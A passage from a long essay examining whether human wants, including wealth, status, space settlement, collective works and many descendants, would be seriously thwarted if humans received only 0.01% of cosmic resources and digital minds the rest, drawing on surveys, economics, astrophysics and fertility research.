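The logarithmic trend must bend somewhere, if only because Killingsworth's scale ends at "Very good". A rise of five points between $15,000 and $250,000 is about four points for each tenfold increase in income. At that rate, 25 tenfold increases would add roughly 100 points, which is the entire scale, so a person at subsistence would have to start at zero.

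Happiness is also the wrong thing to measure for many of the aims that matter here. A missionary could be very happy when most of the galaxy is still unconverted, and still want to convert it. If everyone's happiness levelled off at $90,000, that would show that the desire for happiness is satiable, but not that the missionary's desire to convert the galaxy is.

### Wanting more than other people

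Some wants keep growing because other people keep getting more. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930) divides needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people's situation, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them makes us superior to others. Keynes thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general level of wealth. He thought absolute needs might be met quite soon, after which people would turn to "non-economic purposes". He expected living standards in progressive countries to be four to eight times higher within a century, and suggested that a fifteen-hour week could be enough work to keep people contented.

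Few people work fifteen hours a week. Basu (2024), in *What Keynes's Famous 1930 Essay Got Right and Wrong*, says that Keynes underestimated greed and the drive to keep up one's relative standing. In *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a Clearer Thinking interview about his book *Deep Utopia*, Nick Bostrom guesses that people work perhaps 25% less than they did when Keynes wrote, and that much of the extra output has gone on goods people buy to outdo their neighbours.

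Experiments confirm that people care about rank. In a 1998 survey at the Harvard School of Public Health, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between earning $50,000 where others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 where others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both worlds. About half chose the lower income with the higher rank. Concern about rank was strong for attractiveness and for praise from a supervisor, and weakest for vacation time. *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway 2005) revisited these differences between goods. A later survey of a representative Swedish sample, by Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues, found much the same pattern. Income and cars were highly positional on average, but leisure and car safety were not.

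Rank is a share-based aim, so these results support the objection less than one might expect. Bostrom imagines two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth could satisfy both, even with ten thousand times as many galaxies. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, notes that *Deep Utopia* treats such goods as an exception in a "plastic" world, where technology can deliver virtually anything else on demand. If much of the insatiability in ordinary life comes from wanting to beat other humans, then much of that insatiability gives people no reason to prefer (A), where humans get everything, to (C).

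That changes if people start comparing themselves with digital minds. A man who can't bear to be poorer than a digital mind would be miserable under (C), however many stars he owned. Solnick and Hemenway's participants were comparing themselves with other people, so we can't infer from their choices how common such men would be.

Keynes's two classes also leave out wants like that of a woman who wants to build a thousand cathedrals. She needn't be trying to outdo anyone, and her want isn't much like hunger. Keynes's "purposive" man is closer to her. He cares about the remote results of his actions, and so loves only his cat's kittens' kittens, "and so on forward for ever to the end of cat-dom". Keynes thought this attitude was a delusion that most people would drop once they were rich. But he allowed that it would still be reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being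 reasonable for oneself, and he set no upper limit on that.

Bostrom doesn't expect every want to require so many resources in a world of abundance. Much of what he thinks could fill a life in a "solved world" needs few resources by cosmic standards, including intense pleasure, the contemplation of beauty, and games like golf in which players set themselves an arbitrary goal and forbid the shortcuts. But he is sure that at least some people have "unlimited appetites".

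### What extremely rich people would spend it on

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, starts from an argument for optimism about altruism, which is that self-interested preferences usually have rapidly diminishing returns, while the returns to altruistic ones diminish more slowly or not at all. On this argument, as people get richer, they value each additional unit spent on themselves less, until they value it less than a unit spent on others. From then on, even someone with a weak preference for doing good will spend nearly all additional wealth on it.

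For example, suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(s) + g/1,000,000, where s is what they spend on themselves and g is what they spend on some linear aim. One more unit for themselves adds about 1/s, and one more unit for the linear aim adds a millionth. They therefore spend their first million units on themselves and every unit after that on the linear aim. If they have a billion units, 99.9% of their spending goes to the linear aim.

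MacAskill and Moorhouse accept the arithmetic but doubt the optimistic conclusion. They argue that most resources will go to whichever preference has the slowest diminishing returns, and that this preference may be selfish. Someone could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. They could also want galaxies as collector's items, or ever more shrines to themselves. These preferences are coherent, but MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no evidence that many people have them.

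The argument suggests that premise (1) is hard to test by observing people's behavior. The person in the example spends nothing on the linear aim until they have a million units, so below that level their purchases look exactly like those of someone with a purely logarithmic aim. They might not think to mention the linear aim in a survey either. But if (A) would give them a trillion units and (C) a hundred million, the linear aim would make (C) worth only about 0.011% of (A) to them, even if it had never affected their purchases.

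It doesn't follow that everybody has a hidden linear aim, because even the preference that diminishes slowest may diminish quickly. A person with several bounded aims and one weak logarithmic aim would eventually spend almost everything on the logarithmic one, but (C) would still give them most of what they could have had.

Billionaires are the closest test we have, and they don't behave as the optimistic version predicts. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion. At an assumed real return of 5%, that yields $800 billion a year without touching the principal. They give away about $50 billion a year, or some 6% of that income. Across the whole population, wealth and the proportion people give are barely correlated, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that vastly greater wealth wouldn't raise the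 fraction that goes to altruism by much.

The 6% figure is rightly called "weak" evidence. It depends on an assumed rate of return and counts only one year of giving, so it misses anything billionaires plan to give later or leave in their wills. People who become billionaires may also be unusually fond of accumulating wealth. More importantly, the figure doesn't show what the other 94% is for. An owner who leaves it invested might want to keep control of the company or be saving for a very large project. They might also have bought everything they want and not know what to do with the rest, which would be evidence that their wants had run out.

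### How common are unlimited aims?

Premise (1) requires only that some people have aims that never satiate, and it would be surprising if nobody did. Only a minority seem to hold such aims strongly. Fewer than a quarter of Bain and Bongiorno's participants chose the largest prize, and some of those would have stopped at a larger one if it had been offered. Many other people want to outrank their neighbours, and extra galaxies don't help with that. On this evidence, Shulman and Bostrom's "ordinary human perspective" fairly describes what most people say they want for themselves.

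The evidence is much weaker on faint aims and on what people want for anything besides themselves. The survey's lottery question didn't cover descendants or whether a larger population is better, and nobody's income is high enough to reveal a preference that only appears at a million times today's wealth. Even the survey's largest prize, $100 billion, is tiny compared with an equal share under (C), which would be at least 12,500 stars per person.

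People's stated ideals also seem to depend on their circumstances. The typical American wanted roughly a hundred times as much money as the typical Indian for an absolutely ideal life. In Easterlin's data, the proportion of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bostrom gives the example of a medieval peasant who would have fantasized about continual feasting and rest, and who would be puzzled that people with full fridges and free weekends don't think they live in utopia. A survey like Bain and Bongiorno's would probably have found that the peasant's wants were easily satisfied.

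## Expanding civilization and other great collective works

Someone who wants human civilization to expand could mean several things by that, and policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources, satisfies some of these aims well and others badly.

| What the person wants | Shape of the aim | What (C) delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance against extinction | Bounded | Practically all of it |
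| Exploration | Mostly bounded | Most of it, except getting there first |
| Continued growth | Logarithmic | About 87% |
| Sheer size | Linear | 0.01% |
| Human leadership | Share-based | None of it |

Insurance is the cheapest. Suppose any one settlement has a 50% chance of dying out over some long period, and settlements die out independently. With thirty of them, the chance of losing all thirty is about one in a billion. (C) leaves humans at least 10^14 stars, so extra stars beyond that add practically no safety. A disaster that reached every settlement at once would be just as deadly under (A), where humans own everything. (An attack by digital minds is an exception, but the objection assumes that everyone honours the arrangement.)

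An essay in Nautilus draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make humanity's annihilation more likely. A reply, *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". But if the essay is right, people who want insurance against extinction have even less reason to ask for more stars.

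Exploration depends more on having access to other stars than on owning them. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, calculated the resources needed to send probes everywhere at about 96% of the speed of light, assuming technology that converts matter into energy perfectly. On those figures, one solar system's worth of resources could send over 5,000 tonnes of probes towards each of 10^22 stars. Humans would easily have enough resources to do that under (C), provided the owners of the other stars let them visit.

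Someone who wants growth may care about its rate, in which case they lose nothing under (C) until expansion ends, because the human share grows with the total. Humanity now uses around 2 × 10^13 watts, and 10^18 stars like the Sun would give off 4 × 10^44 watts. Getting from one to the other takes 104 doublings. Under (C), humanity stops about 13 doublings short, which is where the 87% comes from. No policy can satisfy someone who wants growth to go on forever, because the reachable resources are finite.

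Sheer size is the linear aim, and it gives the objection most of its force. But the expansion of the universe limits this aim, with or without digital minds. Sandberg notes that within about 10^11 years, expansion will cut clusters of galaxies off from one another, except where gravity holds them together, as in some superclusters. Even under (A), humanity would end up as separate civilizations that could never contact each other again. Sandberg's round figure for a supercluster is 10^15 stars, and (C) gives humans 10^14 to 10^16. So if the human share were all in one place, someone who wants a single civilization whose parts can still communicate could have one at least a tenth as large as the largest possible.

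With a small share, humans could not lead if leading means holding most of the resources. Even a much larger share that Bostrom and Shulman consider, such as 10%, would not be a majority. A minority can sometimes lead in other ways. Humans would be the largest single owner if the digital minds split into enough factions, and a constitution could give humans extra votes, as some companies do for their founders. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to resources in space could quickly dwarf one without such access and leave it powerless in a conflict. Extra votes would do little for humans if the majority stopped respecting them.

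Human leadership also falls outside epsilon-magnanimity, the principle that very rich powers should fulfil values when doing so takes almost none of their resources. Bostrom and colleagues restrict the principle to values that nobody directly opposes, and digital minds could object to human rule even if it took no resources from them.

### What advocates of space settlement have asked for

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer, wrote in a 1911 letter that Earth is a cradle and that humanity would not stay in it forever. He expected humanity to venture timidly beyond the atmosphere in pursuit of light and space, and then to conquer all the space around the Sun. This sounds like growth and exploration, but the territory he mentions surrounds a single star. Historians usually count Tsiolkovsky among the Russian Cosmists. According to Steve Fuller, in an interview published by the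 Lifeboat Foundation, the Cosmists saw humans as "gods in training" who had to prove they could survive in conditions unlike those on Earth. That test depends on how hard the conditions are, and (C) would leave humans plenty of hard places to try.

Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, proposed building large rotating habitats from lunar and asteroid material. In "The Colonization of Space", published in *Physics Today* in 1974, he estimated that the ultimate limit on the size of the human race in space was at least 20,000 times its size at the time. This is a claim about size, which humanity would reach through continued growth. It doesn't support leadership, since O'Neill hoped that settlers would form small, diverse and largely independent communities. His limit comes to about 80 trillion people, and under (C) each of them could have a star.

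Elon Musk originally presented settling Mars as insurance against extinction. *Making Humans a Multi-Planetary Species*, the text of his 2016 talk, describes a choice between staying on Earth until "some eventual extinction event" and settling other planets. He thought a self-sustaining city on Mars would need a million people, which would take 10,000 trips at 100 people per ship. Practical Ethics' *The goodness of being multi-planetary* discusses a criticism from *The Economist* that this fear of extinction is misplaced. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, reports that Musk would receive a billion shares only if the company's value reaches $7.5 trillion and a permanent Martian colony has at least a million inhabitants.

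Other remarks by Musk go much further. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he wrote of a civilization on Mars "and ultimately expansion to the Universe", which suggests size or growth with no stated end. The filing also quotes him on the excitement of "being among the stars", which is closer to exploration. Musk does not call for human leadership in any of these passages. The mission stated in the filing is to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars", and digital minds could do that too if they are conscious, although News Controller (2026) takes the phrase to mean human intelligence.

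The filing also mentions the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to sort civilizations by how much energy they use. His Type I was close to what humanity already used, but later writers raised it to roughly all the sunlight that reaches a planet, which is more than humanity uses now. A Type II civilization uses the whole output of its star, and a Type III civilization that of its galaxy. SpaceX described a planned constellation of a million satellites as "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to Tesla North's *SpaceX and xAI Officially Merge in Massive Musk Power Play* (2026).

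Each type uses about ten billion times as much energy as the one below, so losing 99.99% of the energy lowers a civilization by less than half a step. If the scale is extended past Type III in the same way, 10^18 Sun-like stars rank at about 3.9 and the human share at about 3.5. A person who values each step equally would be fairly content with (C). But the steps are only a convenient way of writing very large numbers, and someone who cares about the energy itself still loses 99.99% of it.

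Effective accelerationists come closest to wanting the energy itself. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that the universe favours matter that captures more free energy, and that civilization should capture it "at grander and grander scales", an aim that has no end. Yet they also declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. An accelerationist of this kind has no objection to (C), and might prefer (B), which gives digital minds everything.

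### Works that end and works that don't

Many collective works have a plan, so the builders know when they have finished. Work on Cologne Cathedral began in 1248 and ended in 1880. A complete map of a human brain would be a very large project. The map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers at Harvard and Google published in 2024 took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain has more than a million times that volume. Still, either project would need far less than 0.01% of the reachable resources, so (C) delivers 100% of both.

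Keeping a finished work standing is a different aim. If repairs take a fixed amount of energy each year, ten thousand times the energy keeps the building up for ten thousand times as long, which makes preservation linear for anyone who wants it to last as long as possible. Patience might matter more than the size of the share, though. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early can lose a factor of 10^30. On that estimate, humans who saved their 0.01% would get 10^26 times as much out of it as humans who owned everything and used it at once. (Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel disputed the physics behind the estimate in 2019, so the number may be badly wrong.)

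Knowledge is open-ended, but much of it gets harder to acquire so quickly that having 10,000 times the resources adds surprisingly little. In a podcast conversation with Wiblin, Shulman guesses that an economy a trillion times larger might add "an extra week or so" to local weather forecasts. A trillion is twelve tenfold increases, and (C) gives up four of them, which by the same guess would shorten forecasts by two or three days. But some research does scale in proportion to resources. A historian who wants to simulate as many alternative pasts as possible has a linear aim, and (C) is terrible for that aim.

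How much a small human share would limit art depends on whether people want the most works or the best ones. Suppose they want the greatest composer possible, and talent follows a bell curve even at its extremes (a big assumption). The best composer out of 10^35 human lives would be about 12.4 standard deviations above average, while the best out of the 10^31 lives that the human share could support would be about 11.7 above, or 94% as far. People who want as many symphonies as possible, however, would lose 99.99% of them.

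A small share of resources would hold humanity back more in building ever larger monuments than in producing great composers. A pyramid's volume grows with the cube of its height, so builders with 0.01% of the stone can reach 4.6% of the height they could reach with all of it. At these scales, however, gravity limits the height long before the stone runs out. Even a cold ball of hydrogen stops getting wider at a few times the mass of Jupiter, and adding more makes it shrink. Builders could avoid this limit by putting swarms of separate pieces in orbit, and then only their share of resources would limit them.

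### Fedorov's common task

Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, thought that humanity's supreme duty was to bring back everyone who had ever died. He called this the common task. People would use science to achieve it, and would settle other worlds to make room for their ancestors. His followers published his writings after his death as *The Philosophy of the Common Task*.

The goal is finite, and there is enough living space. Roughly a hundred billion people have died, so even on the low estimate the human share is a thousand stars for each of them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that past generations should very plausibly get some consideration, such as more than 1% of humanity's allocation. Under (C), that alone would be at least ten stars per dead person. They mention "more or less accurate replicas" as one way the dead might benefit, alongside carrying out their wishes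 and promoting their values, whereas Fedorov wanted to bring back the people themselves.

The resources needed to find out what the dead were like are unknown. Where the records run out, a future civilization could in principle create every person who might have existed until the right one was among them. (This would also create an enormous number of people who had never lived, which raises its own moral problems.) By Bostrom and colleagues' figure, all the reachable resources could support 10^58 digital lives, which allows 10^47 attempts per dead person. That many attempts could fill in about 156 missing bits, or answers to yes-or-no questions. With 0.01% of the resources, 10^43 attempts per person could fill in about 143. Having the small share instead of all the resources therefore makes a difference only for people about whom between 143 and 156 bits are missing. A human brain has something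 like a hundred trillion connections, so for a Stone Age hunter who left no trace, far too many bits would be missing for even all the resources to be enough.

Much the same is true of any project that can be finished but needs an unknown amount of resources. (C) is worse than (A) only if the project needs more than 0.01% of all resources but no more than 100%, a range of four tenfold steps. About 31 such steps separate today's energy use from the output of all the reachable stars. Someone who thought the amount needed was equally likely to fall in any of those 31 steps would see a 13% chance that the project could be finished under (A) but not under (C). That is a real loss for a person who cares about nothing else, but it is far less than the 99.99% that a linear aim loses.

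### Races for the frontier

A percentage share of resources doesn't specify which stars humans get, or when. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled settlement when nobody enforces property rights in empty systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. Colonies grow for a while, then launch "seeds" towards new stars. They choose how long to wait, how many seeds to send, and how fast and tough to make them. Their average speed is the distance of each flight divided by the time between landings, including the wait before launch. The colonies at the leading edge are those that sustain the highest average speed while leaving, on average, one surviving successor. Colonies that stay to build something lasting fall behind. After enough generations, the colonists at the front are those who value whatever keeps them there. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that leaves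 "charcoal and ash" in place of the easy kindling.

If Hanson is right, unlimited aims could become common even if few people start with them, because those few would have the most descendants at the frontier. But such colonists would hardly fulfill the hopes of Tsiolkovsky or O'Neill, since they would have no time for civilization. Anyone who came later would get a share of what was left.

Sandberg doubts that settlement would waste so much. Probes that jump straight to distant galaxies pass through few generations, so selection has less effect, and the energy spent on speed is tiny compared with the resources the probes can reach. In 2012, on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman imagined a contest between "Locusts", who care only about expanding, and "Eudaimonians", who turn star systems into happy populations. If Sandberg is right, the Eudaimonians could keep up without sacrificing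 much.

Another of Sandberg's results is worse for humans. In an open race between two groups with the same technology, the richer group wins everywhere, because it can send the same probes to the same places at higher speed. The poorer group has a chance only if it takes the richer one by surprise. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads straight for a target 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years, while the poorer one gathers resources nearby first and arrives after 214. But the poorer group wins only because the richer one makes a mistake, and digital minds with 9,999 times as many resources as humans would have the resources to avoid it. Humans who insisted on travelling in biological form would also need heavier ships. If that halved their speed, they could reach only an eighth of the volume.

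So humans would probably get much less than 0.01% from an open race, and would need an agreement made in advance to secure that share. The agreement's wording would matter, because the value of the share depends on which stars it includes. Suppose 1% of stars hold 90% of the value, and digital minds choose first. An average 0.01% of the stars, taken from the remainder, would be worth only about 0.001% of the total. If humans instead took the nearest 0.01%, they would own everything within about 700 million light-years, but would eventually run out of new places to expand into. They could also take a cone extending outwards from Earth, covering about twenty times the area of the full moon in the sky. This would give them fewer nearby stars, but let them expand as far as anyone else.

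No existing law would secure any of this. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the vast majority of resources lie in space, even within the Solar System, so today's territorial arrangements are not a stable framework. Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants behave at the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate. Sandberg adds that nobody can enforce coordination over very large distances, so bad or missing rules could cause major waste once settlements lose contact.

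### How big is big enough?

A defender of (C) can reply that the human share is still enormous in absolute terms. Even the low estimate is about 10^27 times the energy that civilization uses now. Musk's city on Mars, O'Neill's 80 trillion people and Tsiolkovsky's conquest of the space around the Sun would all fit within it and leave almost all of it unused. If we judge (C) by the hopes that people have actually expressed, it fulfils nearly all of them, though not the one in Musk's remark about the universe.

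But those hopes may have been modest only because the people who held them saw no way to do more. Tsiolkovsky stopped at the Sun, and O'Neill based his figure on the material he thought settlers could mine. If someone in 1974 had offered O'Neill 0.01% of his frontier, humanity could have doubled in size, which it has since done without leaving Earth. O'Neill would surely have thought this missed the point, and someone who takes the same attitude to the reachable universe can say the same about (C).

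This answer describes ambition persuasively, but it has a strange consequence if the aim is literally to use a large fraction of what is possible. Owning the only star in a one-star universe would count as complete success and owning 10^16 stars out of 10^20 as failure, yet few people would choose the one-star universe. It makes more sense to say that every additional star is worth something in itself, whatever the total, but anyone who says this has to explain what the additional stars are for. Safety and exploration don't require them, and leadership would require taking most of them away from digital minds. The most natural explanation is that people could live there, but then the aim is more people, or more good lives, and expansion is just the way to get them.

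## Having many descendants

Some people who want humanity to grow want it to grow through their own family or community. This aim seems to have no end, since every descendant can have descendants. But people who say they want descendants may want at least four different things, and policy (C), which gives humans 0.01% of all resources, is bad for only some of these aims.

Most people who want children want to raise them. This aim is bounded because raising children takes more attention than matter, and a parent's attention is limited. A father who spent sixteen hours a day with a hundred children would have less than ten minutes a day for each. Very long lives would loosen this limit, but not enough to be a problem for (C). A woman who raised two children every twenty years for a billion years would have a hundred million of them. They could all live around one star if a star can support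 ten billion people, and each person's equal portion of the human share is at least 12,500 stars.

Other people mainly want their line to continue. Suppose everybody has two children on average, with the number varying at random (a Poisson distribution). One person's line then has about a 20% chance of dying out, nearly all of it in the first few generations. Once there are ten descendants in the same generation, the chance that all ten lines fail is about one in eight million. So this aim is also bounded, and humanity doesn't have to grow at all to fulfil it almost completely. (Someone who wants the line to last as long as physics allows has a linear aim instead, as with preserving a cathedral.)

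A person who wants as many descendants as possible has a linear aim from the start, and (C) fulfils it only 0.01% as well as (A), where humans own everything. They needn't compete with their neighbours, because in a population that mixes freely, anybody whose line survives a few dozen generations is probably an ancestor of everyone alive, so the number of their descendants is the number of humans. They do have to compete if they want descendants who carry a lot of their genes, since each generation of mixing halves an ancestor's contribution.

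Finally, some people want their group to outgrow other groups. This is a share-based aim, so (C) doesn't affect it if the rival groups are all human, but rules it out if they include digital minds.

### How soon a growing family runs out of room

Suppose a population starts with N₀ people and grows at a rate g per year, and the available resources can support K people at once. After t years there are N₀e^(gt) people, so they reach the limit when

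t = ln(K/N₀)/g.

Dividing K by 10,000 shortens this time by ln(10,000)/g, or about 9.21/g. The number of years lost doesn't depend on K, so it is the same whether the resources could support a trillion people or a trillion trillion. The table assumes 8 billion people at the start and room for 10^28 people, or ten billion around each of 10^18 stars.

| Growth per year | Years until humans fill everything | Years until they fill 0.01% | Years lost |
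|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 41,700 | 32,500 | 9,210 |
| 1% | 4,170 | 3,250 | 920 |
| 2.5% | 1,670 | 1,300 | 370 |
| 3.5% | 1,190 | 930 | 260 |

Slow growers lose more years than fast ones, but everybody loses the same fraction of the time, about 22%.

None of these populations could actually grow for that long, because nothing travels faster than light. After 4,170 years the furthest settlers would be at most 4,170 light-years away, well inside the Milky Way. The volume they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so after t years its growth rate is 3/t. That is 1% a year after 300 years and 0.1% after 3,000. A population that keeps growing at 1% a year must eventually outgrow it.

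Near the Sun there is roughly one star for every 250 cubic light-years. If that density held in every direction (it doesn't, because the galaxy is a thin disc), a human population that grew 1% a year and owned every star within reach would run out of room after about 1,870 years. With 0.01% of those stars, it would run out after about 620 years, ignoring roughly the first century, when its share is only a star or two. The gap of about 1,250 years is longer than the 920 years in the table because more stars come within reach during the extra time.

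After that, either population could grow only as fast as the frontier, and once settlers had filled the last galaxy they could reach, neither could grow at all. Going from 8 billion people to 10^28 over ten billion years takes average growth of about four billionths a year. So a person who wants their family to keep growing at any ordinary rate forever will be disappointed even if humans own everything, though a small share would bring the limit sooner.

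It does change the final number of descendants, and here the objection survives. On Bostrom and colleagues' figures, (C) cuts the number of possible future people for each person alive today from about 10^25 to about 10^21. That is still ten billion times as many people as have ever lived. But someone who values each descendant equally, and doesn't count digital minds as heirs, loses 99.99% of what they wanted. It's no comfort to them that the growth would have stopped anyway. (If they value descendants only because more good lives make the world better, their aim is really an ethical view.)

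### How many children people want

Few people behave as if they wanted as many descendants as possible. In rich countries, most people say that two or three children is ideal, and on average they have fewer. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* lists Spain, Italy, South Korea and Singapore among the countries with fewer than 1.5 children per woman, below the level of about 2.1 that keeps a population steady. It reports no sign of societies returning to that level after falling below it. Ideals also seem to depend on upbringing. Using a 2019 survey of 2,340 Chinese adults, *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission* found that people with more siblings considered a larger number of children ideal.

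This is only weak evidence about what people would want under (C), since raising children now takes a great deal of money and time, and nobody has had the option of having ten thousand without spending either. But it suggests that an unlimited wish for descendants is rare, or at least too weak to affect what most people do.

Two religious communities have kept growing fast. The Amish are a Christian group in North America who travel by horse and buggy. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts their population at 421,200, 32% more than in 2017. Amish families have five or more children on average, and at least 85% of the children join the church as young adults. According to Elizabethtown College's *Population Growth*, the Amish had 200 church districts in 1951 and 3,115 in 2025, an average increase of 3.7% a year.

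The college says that the Amish population doubles about every twenty years, which is growth of 3.5% a year. Its own recent figures are lower, with an average of 3.1% since 2017 and 2.5% in the latest year. That could be a slowdown, but I'm not confident that it is. The estimates come from almanacs, newsletters and local informants, and the number of districts rose by 5.5% in the same year.

Israel's Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, are growing at least as fast. Cahaner and Malach (2025), in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, count 1.45 million of them and estimate growth of about 4.2% a year. Regev and Miletzky (2026), in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, use an algorithm to identify Haredim in government records. Their count is 1.31 million, with growth of 3.85% a year, or 3.45% after allowing for people who leave or join. Fertility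 is falling according to both reports. Cahaner and Malach report a drop from 7.5 children per woman in 2003–2005 to 6.5 in 2021–2023, and Regev and Miletzky's current figure is 6.2, the lowest in forty years.

These differences add up over decades. All Israel News reports a projection by the Israel Democracy Institute that 24.4% of Israelis will be Haredi by 2050. Regev and Miletzky expect about 23% by 2065 if fertility stays at 6.2 children per woman, and 18% if it averages 5. They attribute the fall in fertility to the cost of living, women's more demanding jobs and growing awareness of women's well-being. Under (C) the cost of living would stop mattering, but women might still want fewer pregnancies.

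Fast growth also doesn't show that the members of these groups want as many descendants as possible. Some are following a religious command to multiply. A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* suggests that Amish life may select for conformity and community spirit rather than for a desire for children. If so, Amish fertility could drop when circumstances change for the whole community, for example when farmland gets harder to buy.

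### Whether high-fertility groups will take over

Even if few people want many descendants now, more may want them later, because people from large families make up more of each new generation. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, built this into the United Nations' population model. The UN assumes that once a country has gone from large families to small ones, its fertility hovers around a long-term average. Collins and Page instead let average fertility change in each generation by

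h²(θ − f),

where f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average number of children in the family a child comes from, and h² is heritability, the proportion of the variation in fertility that comes from genes. θ is larger than f because large families contain more of the children. If one woman has no children and another has four, the average woman has two, but every child comes from a family of four.

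They set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the usual range of estimates. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, so θ is always f + 1 and fertility rises by 0.3 children per generation. In their median projection for the end of this century, world fertility is 2.21 children per woman and world population is 12.4 billion, compared with 1.82 and 11.3 billion in the UN's model.

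The equation puts no limit on the rise, which is hard to believe. It also implies that fertility should already be climbing in rich countries, but in many of them it has recently hit record lows. Collins and Page acknowledge that new technologies or ways of life could delay the recovery.

Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled that possibility. In their model, people inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but can copy a way of life from anyone. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* explains that 80% of the population starts with a latent preference for small families. Once a low-fertility way of life appears, it spreads quickly among them. But people who prefer large families have more children, who share that preference, and they eventually dominate. Low fertility lasts only if the culture keeps inventing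 new ways of life that promote small families. Contraception, mass education and careers for women have met that condition fairly well over the past century.

The evidence on real families is mixed. *Cross-national patterns of intergenerational continuities in childbearing in developed countries* (2013) found that people from larger families had more children in 46 populations from 28 countries, with no sign that the link was weakening. But *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* found that in France the link was twice as strong for women born in the late 1920s as for women born in the 1960s.

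Even with a link between parents and children, a group grows only if the number of children per woman, multiplied by the fraction who stay, is more than two, ignoring early deaths and converts. The Amish have about five children per woman and about 85% of them stay, which gives a product of about 4.25, so the group roughly doubles in each generation. It would start to shrink if fewer than 40% stayed at current fertility, or if fertility fell below about 2.35 with 85% still staying.

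Galiani and Sosa (2025), in *Composition Beats Collapse*, simulated competition between groups over ten generations, in which parents choose how many children to have and how hard to work at passing on their culture. Groups with high fertility and high retention gained share until the total population grew again. This result depends on both rates staying high, and Haredi fertility has been falling for two decades. But the objection concerns thousands of years, and over that time one group that keeps its high fertility and retention would be enough to make the population grow. If the Amish doubled every twenty years, there would be eight billion of them in under 300 years.

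### Dilution inside the human share

A group like that would be a problem for other humans long before it was a problem for digital minds. Suppose humans divide their 0.01% equally per person, and 1% of them belong to groups that grow at 3.5% a year while everyone else's numbers stay constant. The growing groups become a majority after about 130 years. After about 400 years, each person's portion is one ten-thousandth of what it was, which for the others is as large a reduction as going from (A) to (C). If humans had owned all the resources, each person's portion would have fallen to the same level only 260 years later.

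Inheritance can prevent this if families pass on what they own and have no claim on anyone else's portion. A fast-growing family then divides only its own holdings. A family that starts with 12,500 stars per person and doubles in size every twenty years has one star per person after about 270 years, while a family that stays the same size still has 12,500 per person. This seems fair to the neighbours, but less fair to the children of the large family, who didn't choose its size.

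It is also fragile if everyone has a vote, because the growing families can eventually outvote the rest and redistribute the stars. Bostrom and colleagues discuss this mainly for digital minds, which could copy themselves to win elections, but they note that a human group with stable values and high fertility could do the same more slowly. One remedy they consider is inheritable votes. Parents would split their voting power with their children, so each clan's total would stay constant however large the clan grew. This would protect property but abandon the principle of one person, one vote.

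### The baby machine and limits on births

Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and get a baby every few minutes. At one every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 babies a year. If even a few people used such reactors to have children they couldn't support, they would soon bankrupt any welfare system. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would respond by limiting births, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond large enough to meet each child's needs or by issuing reproductive permits by quota.

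The example is meant to test whether it would be discriminatory to limit how fast digital minds copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if we would accept such limits for humans with the same abilities, it may be acceptable to impose them on digital minds. By the same reasoning, humans who think digital minds shouldn't multiply at everyone else's expense can hardly claim an unlimited right to do so themselves.

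The obvious objection is that restrictions of this kind infringe reproductive liberty, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that they would if applied to humans today. Governments that limited births in the twentieth century sometimes did so through forced sterilization and abortion, and a quota in a future human territory would fall hardest on religious minorities with large families. These are strong reasons to distrust quotas but weaker reasons to oppose a bond, which doesn't interfere with anyone's body and lets people have as many children as they can provide for. Societies have also been able to support reproductive liberty partly because pregnancy takes nine months and raising a child takes years. It isn't obvious that a right people defended under those conditions includes a right to have 105,000 children a year at public expense.

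A bond puts a price on having children. Under (C) everybody starts out rich enough to pay it many times over, so the first people it excluded would live many generations later, after their ancestors had divided the family's stars among too many heirs. As a partial remedy, again for digital minds, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a society could also allow some "free" births, without an endowment, as long as the population grew no faster than the economy. But in a fully settled universe the economy would stop growing, and if people had also stopped dying, there would be no room for free births.

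A person who wants as many descendants as possible loses very little from a bond beyond what they have already lost from (C). They can keep having children until their own resources run out, and the bond only stops them from using other people's.

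## Religious missions

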